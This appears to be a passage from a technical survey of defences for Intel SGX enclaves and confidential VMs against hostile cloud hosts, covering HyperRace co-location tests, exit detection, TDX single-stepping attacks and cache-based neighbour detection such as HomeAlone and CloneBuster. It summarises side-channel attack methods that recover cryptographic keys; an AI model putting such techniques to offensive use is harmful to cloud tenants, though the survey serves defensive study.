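Chen and colleagues measured how often the test rejected threads that shared a core. They ran the same code on four processors and adjusted the threshold to each processor's pass rates. The percentages in the column headings are their target false-alarm rates.

| Processor | Checks passed by A | Checks passed by B | False alarms, target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
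| Core i7-6700 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| Xeon E3-1280 v5 | 96.3% | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| Core i7-7700HQ | 96.5% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Core i5-6200U | 96.8% | 96.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Most of the false-alarm rates were below the target, but at the strictest setting the i5-6200U's rate was three times the target. The researchers attribute this to the checks not being fully independent.

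The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how often the enclave repeats the test. HyperRace tests again after every AEX, and ordinary system interrupts caused about 250 of these per second. At that frequency, a 0.5% rate produces more than one false alarm per second, a 0.03% rate produces one about every 13 seconds, and a 0.004% rate produces one about every 100 seconds. An enclave that shut down at the first failed test would soon shut down because of a false alarm, so HyperRace lets users set a number of retries.

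For missed detections, the researchers put the threads on different cores of the i7-6700 and ran 100,000 tests in each of four situations, with a target of 0.01% false alarms:

- Without further interference, A passed 0.04% of its checks and B 0.07%.
- With both cores at 0.8 GHz, they passed 0.03% and 0.08%.
- With caching disabled, they passed 1.5% and 2.2%.
- With six other threads crowding the variable's L3 cache set, they passed 0.13% and 0.26%.

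The test never failed to detect the separation in 100,000 attempts, which suggests, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate in each situation is below about 0.003%.

These pass rates are so low that a tenant can lower the threshold considerably to avoid false alarms. Chen and colleagues report that their data would have produced no missed detections even with a target false-alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But that target would lower the threshold to about 189 passes, and a host that reached the theoretical limit of 71% would average 183 and sometimes reach the threshold. They used a more cautious target of 10⁻⁶ in their performance experiments, which keeps the threshold at about 235.

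Running 250 tests per second slowed a set of standard benchmark programs by an average of 3.5%, or about 0.14 milliseconds per test. At 1,000 tests per second, the slowdown was 16.6%. These figures exclude the code that watches for exits, which slows programs considerably more.

They also exclude the effect of the shadow thread, which competes with the working thread for the core. With a busy loop on the sibling core, the benchmarks ran at 67% to 98% of their normal speed. The researchers do not count this slowdown as HyperRace overhead, because another customer's program would normally be using the sibling core. But the tenant still has to occupy two logical cores to run one working thread.

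### Limits of the evidence

The four processors are two laptop chips, a desktop chip and a small Xeon, all from Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. The researchers ran the attacks only on the desktop chip. Their argument also relies on measurements of how the known ways of slowing a processor affect the gap and the transfer. They showed that none of these helps the host enough, but the analysis would not cover some other control that slowed the threads without slowing communication between cores.

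The threshold has to match the processor too. B passed 96.8% of its checks on the desktop chip but 94.8% on the Xeon. With the desktop's threshold of 242, two threads that do share a core on the Xeon would fail a single group of checks more than a third of the time. A tenant therefore needs reference measurements from the same model of processor, taken on a machine it trusts, because a malicious host could distort them.

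Even a correct result covers only one core, and some processor attacks work between cores. TechNewsWorld reported on one, CrossTalk, which leaks data across cores through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed.

Sole use of a core is still valuable on newer chips. *ÆPIC Leak* describes a flaw in several Intel processors, including the Ice Lake generation of Xeon servers. The processor fails to initialise some registers, so privileged software can read leftover data in them from enclaves on the same physical core.

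Intel does not seem to offer enclave developers a standard way to make this check. On Intel's community forum, the developer Edwardbr asked how an enclave could verify that it held both threads of a core before handling sensitive data. Intel's support staff replied that they had not been able to get an answer from engineering.

### Using the test against speculative-execution attacks

Speculative-execution attacks on SGX, such as Foreshadow, are more damaging than ordinary side channels because they can extract any data in enclave memory, even data the program is not using. In *Defeating Speculative-Execution Attacks on SGX with HYPERRACE*, Chen, Li and other HyperRace researchers extended their design to deal with these attacks. They assume that Intel's fixes will not stop every future variant, and that an attacker must run code on the enclave's core at the same time, interrupt the enclave,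 or attack while no enclave code is running.

The co-location test deals with code on the same core. Interruptions are harder, because the original HyperRace has to tolerate some of them, and in this type of attack a single interruption might expose everything in memory. The extended design therefore allows none while a protected function is running:

1. The host disables interrupts on the two logical cores.
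2. The enclave runs the co-location test once, then decrypts its secrets and does its work.
3. Before it finishes, it encrypts the secrets again with a new key and erases the key from memory.
4. It checks whether an AEX has occurred, and produces a signed report of the result only if there was none.

The processor can rederive the encryption key when the enclave needs it, so the key does not have to stay in memory between calls. The host still has to cooperate, but the enclave can detect whether it did.

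On a laptop with an i7-7820HQ, the benchmarks ran between 0.1% and 6% faster than unprotected versions. Interrupts no longer delayed them, and the enclave needed only one test per call. However, the researchers implemented only the parts that software can provide. An attacker who stole the attestation keys could forge a report from any enclave. To prevent that, Intel would have to change SGX instructions so that these keys never appear in enclave memory. The approach suits short functions better than a server that runs continuously. The researchers suggest that most platforms could tolerate about a second without interrupts.

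### Data races that the host controls

HyperRace assumes that the host cannot decide the order in which the two threads read and write. *Controlled Data Races in Enclaves* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2023) shows how much control over this order a host can have when an enclave allows more than one thread. In the attack it describes, the host starts an additional thread and calls an enclave function while another call is still in progress. The host then uses timer interrupts or page faults to stop each thread at a chosen instruction, so a bug that would normally appear only by chance appears every time.

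An analysis tool found 1,780 data races in four SGX development kits and eight open-source projects, of which about 6% were false positives, according to a manual review. In Microsoft's Open Enclave kit, for example, one thread could keep resetting the starting value of a random-number function, which made the numbers predictable in another thread.

The same method could in principle defeat HyperRace's statistical test. If the threads were on different cores, the host could pause A just after it writes, wait for B's value to arrive, and then let A read it. If the host did this to both threads throughout the test, enough checks would pass. But every pause causes an AEX, and HyperRace looks for AEXs at the end of the test and repeats the test if it finds one. The measured error rates therefore apply only to tests that ran without interruption, and a host that could hide an AEX from the enclave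 could forge a pass.

HyperRace needs at least two threads, which conflicts with the simplest protection against controlled data races, allowing only one thread in the enclave. Of the 73 projects that Chen, Lin and Zhang collected, 29 had this limit. A developer who adds HyperRace to a single-threaded program gives the host a second way to enter the enclave, and must ensure that the host can use it only to run the shadow thread. Otherwise the host could use it to call one of the program's ordinary functions while another call is running, which may not be safe.

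### Servers and confidential VMs

No published work appears to have replicated the test on large server processors or in confidential VMs. On a server with two CPU chips, transfers between the chips should take longer than transfers within one, so threads on different chips should be easier to detect. The test could mistake two cores for one if they communicate fast enough. If neighbouring cores shared an L2 cache, for example, a value might pass between them in less than the 89 to 96 cycles that HyperRace allows.

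A confidential VM has some advantages over an enclave in this test. The host cannot write to its private memory, so the protected variable should still work. With a trusted timestamp counter, the guest could also time the exchange directly instead of comparing two speeds. But the hypervisor can still move the guest's virtual processors to other cores after the test. HyperRace detects such moves through the memory area where SGX saves registers during an AEX, and a confidential VM would need another way to detect them.

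## Keeping a verified core after the test has passed

The host can move a thread as soon as a co-location test ends, but in SGX moving it always causes an asynchronous enclave exit (AEX). HyperRace therefore checks for AEXs throughout the program's run and repeats the data-race test whenever it finds one.

### A marker among the saved registers

HyperRace detects an AEX through the save area in enclave memory where the processor stores a thread's registers, a technique that Chen and colleagues took from Gruss and colleagues:

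1. Each of the two threads writes a 0 into the slot where the processor would save its instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.
2. An AEX overwrites the 0 with a real address.
3. The working thread reads both slots at frequent intervals. If either has changed, it resets the markers and repeats the co-location test with the shadow thread.
4. At the end of the test it reads the slots again, in case an AEX occurred during the test.

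The working thread has to read the shadow thread's slot as well as its own. Otherwise the host could interrupt only the shadow thread and run a spy program in its place.

The program can detect an AEX only when it next checks the marker, and until then the enclave may be running beside a spy. HyperRace therefore checks at the start of every basic block, a stretch of code that always runs from beginning to end without branching. Which block runs next often depends on a secret, so a check at each block stops the enclave before a spy can observe a series of such choices. It also checks inside long blocks to limit what a spy can learn from the data the program reads.

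Each check takes two memory reads and two comparisons, which is a lot of extra work in a block of only a few instructions. With one check per block, the nbench programs took 42.8% longer on average, with a range of 0.8% to 129.3%. With an additional check every five instructions, they took 101.8% longer on average, with a range of 3.5% to 223.7%. The 129.3% slowdown was for the assignment program, whose main loop has blocks of three or four instructions.

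Cryptographic code showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues protected eight algorithms with a check every 20 instructions within each block, which slowed them by an average of 36.4%, including the repeated co-location tests. AES decryption, which has long blocks, slowed by only 2.2%, while an elliptic-curve key exchange took about twice as long.

The shadow thread slows the program further. The assignment program ran at 83.9% of its normal speed with a busy loop on the sibling core. With one check per block as well, it would take about 2.29 ÷ 0.839 ≈ 2.7 times as long as an unprotected copy with the core to itself. Checking for exits adds far more time than the repeated co-location tests, which added 3.5%.

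### Varys and a limit on exits

After an AEX, HyperRace continues if the threads still share a core, even though the host may have learned something from the exit. According to Chen and colleagues, an AEX clears the stored address translations but leaves the caches and the branch predictor unchanged. The host can therefore interrupt the enclave, examine the traces it left in the L1 cache, and resume both threads on the same core, and the next co-location test will pass.

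Varys, which Oleksenko, Trach and colleagues presented in 2018, pairs each enclave thread with another on the same core and uses a handshake between them to check the placement, as HyperRace does. It also checks for AEXs at intervals and shuts the enclave down if they come too often. To remove traces from the caches, it evicts the enclave's data by loading dummy data. Eviction alone can't guarantee that the host finds no traces, because an enclave can't run any code at the moment of an AEX, but the limit on exits restricts how many times the host can inspect the cache.

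HyperRace tolerates ordinary interrupts because an exit only triggers another test, whereas Varys needs a machine on which benign exits are rare enough to distinguish from an attack. A tenant using Varys therefore depends on the operator to configure the host well, since a badly configured one causes false alarms. Both systems need Hyper-Threading enabled and an operating system that schedules the paired threads on the same core. Neither protects the L3 cache.

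Varys has lower overhead. In *QuanShield*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give its original overhead as 15% and attribute this to less frequent checks. They also object that an attacker can interrupt an enclave several times and stay below the limit. The host also controls the innocent exits, which makes this easier. It could turn off the regular timer interrupts on the enclave's core and use all the permitted exits for spying.

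The Varys source code is not public, so Cui and colleagues built their own version from its description to measure the trade-off. Their version left out the handshake and the cache eviction, and stopped the program at the first AEX it found. They ran nbench programs without an attack to measure the slowdown, then interrupted them after nearly every instruction and counted the interruptions before each program stopped.

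| Instructions between checks | Average slowdown | Interruptions before the program stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 6 to 7 |
| 8 | 29% | 11 to 15 |
| 16 | 18% | 17 to 20 |
| 32 | 11% | 23 to 36 |

These figures come from a competitor's reconstruction of Varys, so they are better evidence about the overhead of frequent checks than about Varys itself. They still show why some observations will go undetected in a low-overhead version.

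QuanShield, the competing design, allows no interruptions. It stores addresses that the program needs in a part of the save area that an AEX overwrites. After an AEX, the program loads an invalid address and crashes, so it needs no separate code to count exits. The average slowdown on nbench was about 10%. Because even one stray interrupt crashes the enclave, Cui and colleagues had to modify the Linux kernel to keep interrupts off the core. They also ran their experiments with Hyper-Threading off, but an enclave cannot verify that setting, so a tenant who relied on QuanShield would still need a co-location test.

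### Notification by the processor

AEX-Notify can reduce the need for constant checking. This SGX feature runs a handler inside an enclave when a thread resumes after an AEX. A thread turns it on by setting a byte in its save area, according to an Intel white paper. Phoronix, in *Intel SGX Async Exit Notification "AEX Notify" Lands In Linux 6.2*, reported that new Intel processors would support the feature, and that some older ones might after a microcode update.

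An enclave could start a new co-location test from this handler, but that would not catch every move. If the host suspends the shadow thread and never resumes it, no handler runs, and the working thread continues beside whatever the host has put in its place. The working thread would still have to require regular replies from the shadow thread or check its marker.

Constable and colleagues designed AEX-Notify mainly to stop single-stepping, in which the host sets a timer so that the enclave executes exactly one instruction between interrupts. *AEX-NStep* (2025) reports that the feature prevents exact single-stepping but still allows two related attacks. In one, the host lets the enclave run only a couple of instructions at a time and averages the results over many runs. In the other, the host interrupts the enclave at controlled intervals and counts the interrupts to learn which of two branches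 of different length the program took. The researchers used the counting attack to extract cryptographic keys.

*AEX-NStep* also concludes that AEX-Notify is unsuitable for machines with SMT enabled. That is a problem for HyperRace and Varys, which need SMT. Holding both logical cores may remove part of the problem, because a program outside the enclave then cannot use the sibling core. But the host could still attack after the enclave loses one of the cores and before it detects the loss.

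### Attacks that look like normal operation

A limit on exits works only if attacks cause more of them than normal operation does. Jiang, Soriente and Karame challenged this assumption in *On the Challenges of Detecting Side Channel Attacks in SGX*. Their attacker controls the operating system and can restart the enclave without limit. It extracts only a small part of the key in each run, so it disturbs each run very little.

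One of their targets was an exponentiation routine from the cryptographic library libgcrypt, with a 256-bit secret. The routine processes one bit per loop iteration, which takes about 46,000 clock ticks for a 0 and 93,000 for a 1. The researchers used trial runs to learn when the routine would reach each bit, then used page faults to time a single iteration per run. They also tried a version that monitored the L3 cache from another core and caused no exits. They took nine samples for each bit and chose the majority result.

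| Situation | AEXs per run | Run time | Bits recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.4 | 5.63 ms | – |
| No attack, with a compiler running on the machine | 14.4 | 5.78 ms | – |
| Page-fault attack on one bit per run | 3.0 | 5.67 ms | 85.5% |
| L3 cache attack on nine bits per run | 1.3 | 5.62 ms | 99.7% |
| Conventional page-fault attack on all the bits | 832 | 11.50 ms | 97.9% |

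The conventional attack is easy to detect because it causes hundreds of exits and doubles the run time. Attacking one bit per run causes fewer exits than a compiler does without any attack. Sampling 256 bits nine times each requires 2,304 runs, which take only about 13 seconds at 5.67 ms per run, plus the time needed to restart the enclave.

The researchers then tried to separate attacks from normal runs by setting a limit on AEXs per run. With the compiler running, they tested limits from two to ten. Every limit flagged at least 63% of the normal runs of the exponentiation routine, and limits of five or more missed all the attacks. Counting cache misses worked no better. The L3 attack caused about 276 misses per run, compared with 123 in an undisturbed run and about 6,000 when a database was running on the same machine.

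Outside cryptography, they attacked a program that recognises handwritten digits. They inferred 55% of its answers while causing about eight exits per run, whereas a conventional attack inferred 65% but caused more than 3,000.

The most direct evidence is against T-SGX, which uses Intel's memory transactions to hide page faults from the host and raises an alarm if a transaction aborts too often. When the researchers tested the actual software, it had to tolerate two aborts per transaction to avoid frequent false alarms. At that setting it missed their attack, which recovered 71% of the exponentiation secret. They could not test Varys, which had become part of a commercial product, or a complete copy of Déjà Vu, which its developers no longer maintained, so they used a hypothetical monitor with access to exits, run time and cache misses. They therefore only inferred that those two systems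 would miss the attacks, but the inference is plausible because the attacks lengthened a run by less than 2%.

HyperRace was not part of the experiment either, and it does not depend on a threshold. It would detect an extra page fault and repeat the co-location test, but the test would pass because the threads would not have moved. The L3 attack would not trigger a test, since it runs on a different core. In both cases HyperRace would be correct that the enclave had its core to itself, but the attacker would still obtain the enclave's key.

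The attack requires the host to know the victim's code and run it repeatedly with the same secret, and the routine's timing or memory accesses must depend on that secret. The researchers used an old version of libgcrypt with known leaks. An enclave could refuse to run without an authorised request, but this does not help a public service, which has to accept requests from strangers. The enclave also cannot rely on a stored record of small anomalies across runs, because SGX does not guarantee that stored data is current, and the host could supply an old copy each time the enclave starts.

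### Interruptions of confidential VMs

A guest in a confidential VM has no equivalent of HyperRace's marker by default. The hypervisor stops and resumes virtual processors beneath the guest's operating system, and a program in the guest continues from the same instruction with no sign that it stopped. Düppel (Zhang and Reiter, 2013), an earlier system mentioned by Chen and colleagues, placed similar markers in the control data of ordinary virtual machines to detect when the hypervisor had switched between them. Düppel predates confidential VMs, so a tenant could not assume its markers would work against a hostile hypervisor.

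Even with a marker, HyperRace's approach would be hard to apply to a whole virtual machine. A compiler can add checks to every block of one enclave program, but a confidential VM also contains an operating system and many libraries, and the guest's own scheduler moves programs among its virtual processors. A tenant would have to keep a sensitive program and its shadow thread on two fixed virtual processors, then use gaps in the trusted timestamp counter to decide when to repeat the co-location test. The program could easily miss short gaps unless it read the counter very often, which would bring back much of HyperRace's overhead.

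Intel's TDX has a built-in defence against single-stepping, the most extreme form of interruption. According to Wilke's doctoral thesis, it consists of a test that looks for signs of single-stepping and a prevention mode that the test activates. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, in *TDXdown* (2024), defeated the test by slowing the processor. heise's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions* explains that TDX looked for guests that ran for less than a certain time between interruptions. At a low enough frequency, even one instruction took longer than that, so prevention mode never started. This is the frequency attack on enclave clocks in a different setting. Prevention mode also had a weakness that let the host count the instructions a guest had executed.

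Intel improved the test in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. It planned no fix for instruction counting and instead referred developers to its guidance on writing resistant software. Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) describes the countermeasure as defence in depth, an extra layer that TDX's security is not supposed to depend on.

*TDXploit* (2025) reports that the improved test stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time, then presents a new one that can step through a guest at one instruction every 3.7 milliseconds. At that rate, a function of 10,000 instructions would take 37 seconds instead of a few microseconds, and a guest that timed the function would almost certainly notice. But a host that followed Jiang and colleagues' strategy might step through only 20 instructions in each run. That would take 74 milliseconds, which a guest could mistake for an ordinary pause on a busy machine.

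*TDXploit* also found a way to monitor a guest's cache use that worked despite Intel's defences and required no memory shared between attacker and victim. The researchers used it to recover a complete AES key from 8,986 encryptions by a vulnerable implementation. They concluded that TDX needed further protection against both kinds of attack.

Wilke showed that a hypervisor can also single-step a guest on AMD's SEV-SNP, and published software for doing so. SEV-SNP's restrictions on injected interrupts do not prevent this, because single-stepping depends on interrupts that return the core to the hypervisor.

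## Detecting other tenants on the same machine through the shared cache

A co-location test covers only one core, and a program on another core can still watch an enclave through the L3 cache, as in Jiang and colleagues' attack. A tenant can avoid this by renting an entire machine, but then has to trust the operator to keep everyone else off it. The operator has a financial reason to let others on. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) lists the cheapest dedicated servers at $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, more than ten times the cost of running the same workload on a serverless platform, where customers' short programs share machines.

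Customers have wanted to check such promises since the early years of cloud computing. *HomeAlone* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2011) reports that NASA and Amazon spent seven months negotiating one contract because they disagreed over NASA's right to inspect the hardware. The paper's system, also called HomeAlone, lets a tenant check for other tenants from inside its own virtual machines (VMs). The tenant keeps these VMs out of one part of the cache and watches that part for activity it can't explain.

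HomeAlone assumes a neutral provider, which neither helps with the test nor changes its software or hardware to defeat it. A neighbour might be on the machine because of a configuration error, or because the provider is cutting costs without hiding it. Zhang and colleagues saw little reason for a provider to help a spy, since it could already read an ordinary VM's data through the hypervisor. But a hypervisor cannot read a confidential VM's memory, so a hostile host does have a reason to put a spy on a nearby core and hide it.

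### Fill, wait and re-read

The test machine had a 3 GHz Intel Core 2 Quad processor with four cores and two 6 MB L2 caches, each shared by two cores. It had no L3 cache, so HomeAlone monitored L2. The hypervisor was Xen, and the tenant ran four VMs.

A page's physical address determines which cache sets can hold its data. On this processor the pages fell into 6 MB ÷ (24 slots per set × 4 kB) = 64 groups, which programmers call colours. A VM can therefore stay out of part of the cache by not using pages of certain colours. HomeAlone set aside one-sixteenth of the cache, or 256 of its 4,096 sets, and used it as follows:

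1. One VM picks the part of the cache at random and tells the tenant's other VMs.
2. Each VM moves its data out of the corresponding pages into a reserve of other pages, then confirms that it has done so.
3. A randomly chosen VM fills the vacated sets with its own data.
4. It waits 30 milliseconds, then times how long it takes to read the data again, as in Prime+Probe.
5. It asks the other VMs how much input and output they performed in the meantime.
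6. After a random delay of one to five seconds, it passes the task to another randomly chosen VM. The VMs decide after 25 measurements.

The 30 ms wait gives an active neighbour time to disturb the cache, but is short enough that the hypervisor is unlikely to move the measuring VM to another core. The random choices make the measurements more independent of one another. They also mean that a neighbour trying to avoid the watched sets would have to probe the cache to find them.

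### Telling a neighbour from the hypervisor

Even when a tenant is alone on the machine, there is always some cache activity from Xen and from the management VM, which handles disk and network traffic for all the other VMs.

Zhang and colleagues first tried to detect a neighbour from a single measurement. They set the threshold so that 1% of measurements without a neighbour would cause a false alarm. When they fixed each VM to a core, with the neighbour and the measuring VM on the same cache, the test detected every neighbour that read memory at least 1,000 times a second. When they let Xen move the VMs around, as clouds normally do, it detected at most about 6.5%. The measuring VM was often on a different cache from the neighbour, and the management VM's activity looked like a neighbour's.

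The final version uses the pattern across all 25 measurements. Without a neighbour, the read times form two clusters, a fast one when the management VM is on the other cache and a slower one when it is on the same cache. HomeAlone sets a threshold just above the average of each cluster and counts how many measurements fall below each threshold. A neighbour lowers these counts, either by causing very slow reads or by leaving the cache quiet less often. HomeAlone raises an alarm if either count is too low.

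Suppose that without a neighbour 90% of measurements fall below the higher threshold, an average of 22.5 out of 25. The chance that fewer than 18 do is about 0.2%, and the chance that fewer than 19 do is about 1%. If the tenant accepts a total false alarm rate of 1%, or 0.5% for each count, HomeAlone raises the alarm when fewer than 18 measurements fall below this threshold.

The thresholds depend on how busy the tenant's own VMs are, because their disk and network traffic makes the management VM busier. HomeAlone sorts this traffic into 20 levels and uses separate thresholds for each. These were calculated from 20,000 measurements on a machine without a neighbour. A tenant could take the measurements on the rented machine, assuming that nobody else is there yet, but if a neighbour is already present, its activity would be included in the baseline. Measuring on an identical machine elsewhere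 is safer but may require the provider's help.

### Detection rates and overhead

The neighbours in the main experiment ran seven benchmark programs, including video encoding, data compression and financial calculations. Zhang and colleagues also tried idle VMs and a spy that ran Prime+Probe on the cache continuously. The false-alarm rate was about 1% throughout.

| Neighbour | Detected in 25 measurements |
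|---|---|
| Benchmark programs on one core | 84% to 100% |
| Benchmark programs on two cores | 90% to 100% |
| Idle Windows 7 | 70% |
| Idle Linux | almost 15% |
| Spy probing all 256 watched sets | 85% |
| Spy probing 32 of the watched sets | 20% |

A spy that paused for a second or more between probes was harder to detect. One that probed 32 cache sets every ten seconds would probably escape detection, but it would also learn very little.

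A tenant can improve these figures by repeating the test. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect for the hardest benchmark, which a single HomeAlone test detected 84% of the time. If the tenant runs ten tests and requires at least five alarms, it detects the neighbour more than 99.8% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 3 in 100 million. The idle Linux VM requires more tests. With 100 tests and a threshold of eight alarms, the tenant would miss it about 1% of the time. At about 75 seconds per test, this would take roughly two hours.

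Both calculations assume that the tests are independent. Errors with a lasting cause, such as a hypervisor update that makes the cache busier, would affect every test, so repeating the tests would not remove them.

The benchmarks ran 0.5% to 4.6% slower during detection. Moving data out of the watched part of the cache also paused each VM for a fraction of a second, though a better implementation could move a few pages at a time.

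### Larger processors and busier machines

Few people have built tools that let tenants detect neighbours since 2011, but attackers have continued to study the same measurements. To spy on a victim through a cache, they first need to get a VM onto the victim's machine and confirm that it is there. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer, Shacham and Savage, 2009) is a well-known example that used cache measurements on rented machines, and Zhang and colleagues built on it.

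In *Catch Me if You Can* (2019), Atya, Qian and colleagues tested more than 50,000 pairs of VMs on Amazon's EC2 cloud over five months. Cloud providers had blocked the mapping technique from 2009, but contention for shared hardware still revealed when VMs were on the same machine. When the researchers controlled both VMs, they had one repeatedly lock the memory bus while the other timed its memory accesses. These took about three times as long if the VMs shared a machine. In a similar test using the L3 cache, accesses took about 1.8 times as long.

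About 21% of the pairs shared a machine, and more than 90% of those also shared an L3 cache. The test for a shared core succeeded in only 9% of cases. On these machines, watching one L3 cache would therefore have covered most but not all neighbours.

The task was harder when the researchers controlled only one VM, as a real attacker would, and had to infer sharing from the response times of a service on the other VM. Their best new method compared network delays to the two VMs from several places and was about 86% accurate. One of its simpler variants took 15 to 26 minutes per attempt.

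On Intel's server chips since the Skylake-SP generation, data in a core's private cache may not be in the L3 cache. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) explains that a shared directory called the snoop filter keeps track of such data. When a set in the filter runs out of room, the filter drops an entry, and the core loses the corresponding data from its private cache. A program can therefore detect activity on other cores by watching the filter much as it would watch a cache.

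To monitor a cache set, a program must first find enough of its own addresses that map to it. This is difficult because the program has no access to its physical addresses. Zhao and colleagues tested four versions of the standard methods, which succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on a quiet laboratory machine but only 3% to 56% of the time on Google's Cloud Run service. Success rates on Cloud Run were no better between 3 and 5 a.m.

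Other tenants' activity was the cause. On Cloud Run, background programs accessed an average L3 set 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 times on the quiet machine. The researchers developed faster methods that prepared all 57,344 sets of a 28-slice processor in 2.4 minutes on average, with a median success rate of 99.1%. The best existing method would have needed about 14.6 hours.

A tenant with a dedicated machine is looking for the cache activity that an attacker would consider noise. A cache 40 times busier than expected is easy to notice if the measurement is quick. HomeAlone's 30 ms wait would be too long on these processors, because each set has only 11 slots and would receive about nine accesses in that time even on the quiet machine. With a wait of 0.1 ms, a set would receive an average of 0.03 accesses on the quiet machine and 1.15 on the busy one.

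The contrast would be smaller in practice. Zhao and colleagues' quiet machine ran little besides their own program, while a rented server also runs a hypervisor and the tenant's own work. A single idle neighbour would also add much less activity than a full Cloud Run machine. A tenant would have to measure its own false-alarm rate before relying on the test.

More recent attackers often detect a shared machine without using the cache. Shao and colleagues studied how serverless platforms assign programs to machines and managed to place programs from different accounts on the same machine in Microsoft's Azure Functions. Their method relies on recognising a machine they have seen before, for example from its clock. This works for two programs that can share their measurements, but a tenant can't do that with an unknown neighbour, so it still needs a test based on contention.

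### When the host hides the neighbour

HomeAlone's results do not apply to a hostile host, because the host can suspend the neighbour while the tenant measures. Each test contains 25 waits of 30 ms, or 0.75 seconds in total, spread over about 75 seconds. A host that paused the neighbour only during those waits would reduce the neighbour's running time by 1%.

The host can also detect that a test is coming. HomeAlone's VMs must request that Xen exchange their pages before they start a test. Xen gave these guests their physical addresses, but most newer VMs, including confidential ones, have only addresses that the host's tables translate. A confidential VM would have to find its cache sets by experiment, as Zhao and colleagues did, or get help from the host. The host could recognise the experiment from the pages the guest uses.

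Instead of pausing a neighbour during a test, the host could divide the cache among VMs, which some processors allow. The neighbour could then keep running without evicting any of the tenant's data. It cannot spy through that cache while the division is in place, but the host can remove the division after the test.

The tenant could respond by watching the cache all the time. The host would then have to suspend the tenant whenever the neighbour runs. The tenant would find its data missing from the cache afterwards, but the hypervisor's own code can also evict that data during a pause, even if there is no neighbour. Frequent long pauses on a supposedly dedicated machine would be suspicious, though they would not prove that there is a neighbour.

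An illustrative example shows how far a tenant can trust a test that finds no neighbour. Suppose 5% of tenants who pay for a dedicated machine are sharing it. The test detects a neighbour on 80% of shared machines and falsely reports one on 1% of unshared machines. Of 10,000 such tenants, 500 share a machine and 9,500 do not.

- If no host interferes, the test misses 100 of the 500 neighbours and gives a correct quiet result to 9,405 of the other tenants. A tenant with a quiet result therefore has a 100 ÷ 9,505 ≈ 1% chance of sharing.
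- If the hosts silence every neighbour during tests, the 500 sharing tenants get quiet results as often as everyone else, 99% of the time. A quiet result leaves the chance of sharing at 5%.

An alarm is much more informative if the host does not interfere. There would then be 400 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a tenant that gets an alarm has about an 81% chance of sharing the machine. A host could also create false alarms by using the cache itself, but that would only make an honest service look dishonest.

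Repeating the test cannot rule out a hidden neighbour. Suppose half of the 500 shared machines have a host that hides the neighbour. Enough quiet results would eventually rule out the other 250, but the chance of sharing could not fall below 250 ÷ 9,750 ≈ 2.6%, because the machines with hidden neighbours would remain. A detection is still evidence of sharing, but a quiet result only helps rule out neighbours that cannot hide.

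### CloneBuster and neighbours that cannot hide

An enclave that finds no sign of a neighbour in the cache can rely on that result more if it is looking for a copy of itself. SGX does not limit how many copies of an enclave a host can start, and all the copies on a machine can read data that any of them has saved. A host could get around a password manager's limit on guesses by spreading the guesses among several copies. In *No Forking Way*, Briongos, Soriente and colleagues (2023) examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to such attacks. Three of these used hardware counters to stop the host from restoring old data, but the counters did not stop it from running several copies.

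CloneBuster lets copies of an enclave on the same machine detect each other through the L3 cache. All copies fill the same group of cache sets and continually check whether their data is still there. On the processors considered, the enclave controls six of the address bits that select a cache set, and the operating system, which chooses the enclave's physical memory, controls four. Fixing the six bits leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible sets in each slice of the cache, so CloneBuster monitors all 16. In simulations that monitored fewer sets, some memory layouts kept two copies from detecting each other.

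Each cache set on the test processor had 16 slots, and each copy filled 12 of them. Two copies need 24 slots, so they always evict some of each other's data. An unrelated program can use up to four slots in a set without causing an alarm.

Cooperation makes detection easier because both copies of a CloneBuster enclave know where to signal and use enough of the cache to be noticed. HomeAlone, by contrast, has to detect any kind of program, including one that does almost nothing. A copy of a CloneBuster enclave also can't avoid signalling, since the signalling is part of its code. If the host removed that code, the enclave's identity would change, and it could not open data that the original had saved for its own identity alone.

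Running the copies in turn does not help the host much either. If the host suspends the first copy to run the second, the second overwrites the first one's data in the cache, and the first detects this when it resumes. Extra activity from the host causes false alarms but rarely hides a copy. When Briongos and colleagues deliberately disturbed the watched cache sets, the rate of missed detections stayed below 1%.

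They tested CloneBuster on a six-core Xeon E-2176G, both on an otherwise idle machine and with other programs using nearly all of the processor. The simplest classifier, which counts how many reads in a series were slow, was among the best. These are its error rates with 12 slots per set:

| Other programs running | Missed, 1 read | Missed, 256 reads | False alarms, 1 read | False alarms, 256 reads |
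|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| Video encoder | 8.2% | 0.3% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| Database | 4.3% | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Compiler | 6.8% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Image processing | 9.1% | 3.2% | 10.4% | 3.4% |

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026), a follow-up by the CloneBuster researchers, reports similar accuracy when a program is using the cache heavily in the background. CloneBuster slowed a set of cryptographic programs by an average of just under 5%, and its counting thread caused more than half of that slowdown.

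The low false-alarm rates apply to very short periods. A series of 256 reads takes about 115,000 cycles, while one RSA signature took 17.4 million cycles on the same machine, or about 150 series. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per series, the chance of at least one false alarm during the signature would be about 36% if the errors are independent, or about 7% with series of 1,024 reads. CloneBuster is therefore better suited to protecting brief critical steps, such as updating a counter, than to running all the time with an enclave that stops at the first alarm.

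A hostile host can still slow the counting thread by running other programs on the same core, which makes a slow read look fast. The published version does not handle this, though Briongos and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the count looks abnormal. They also could not establish whether CloneBuster would detect every strategy based on occasional interruptions.

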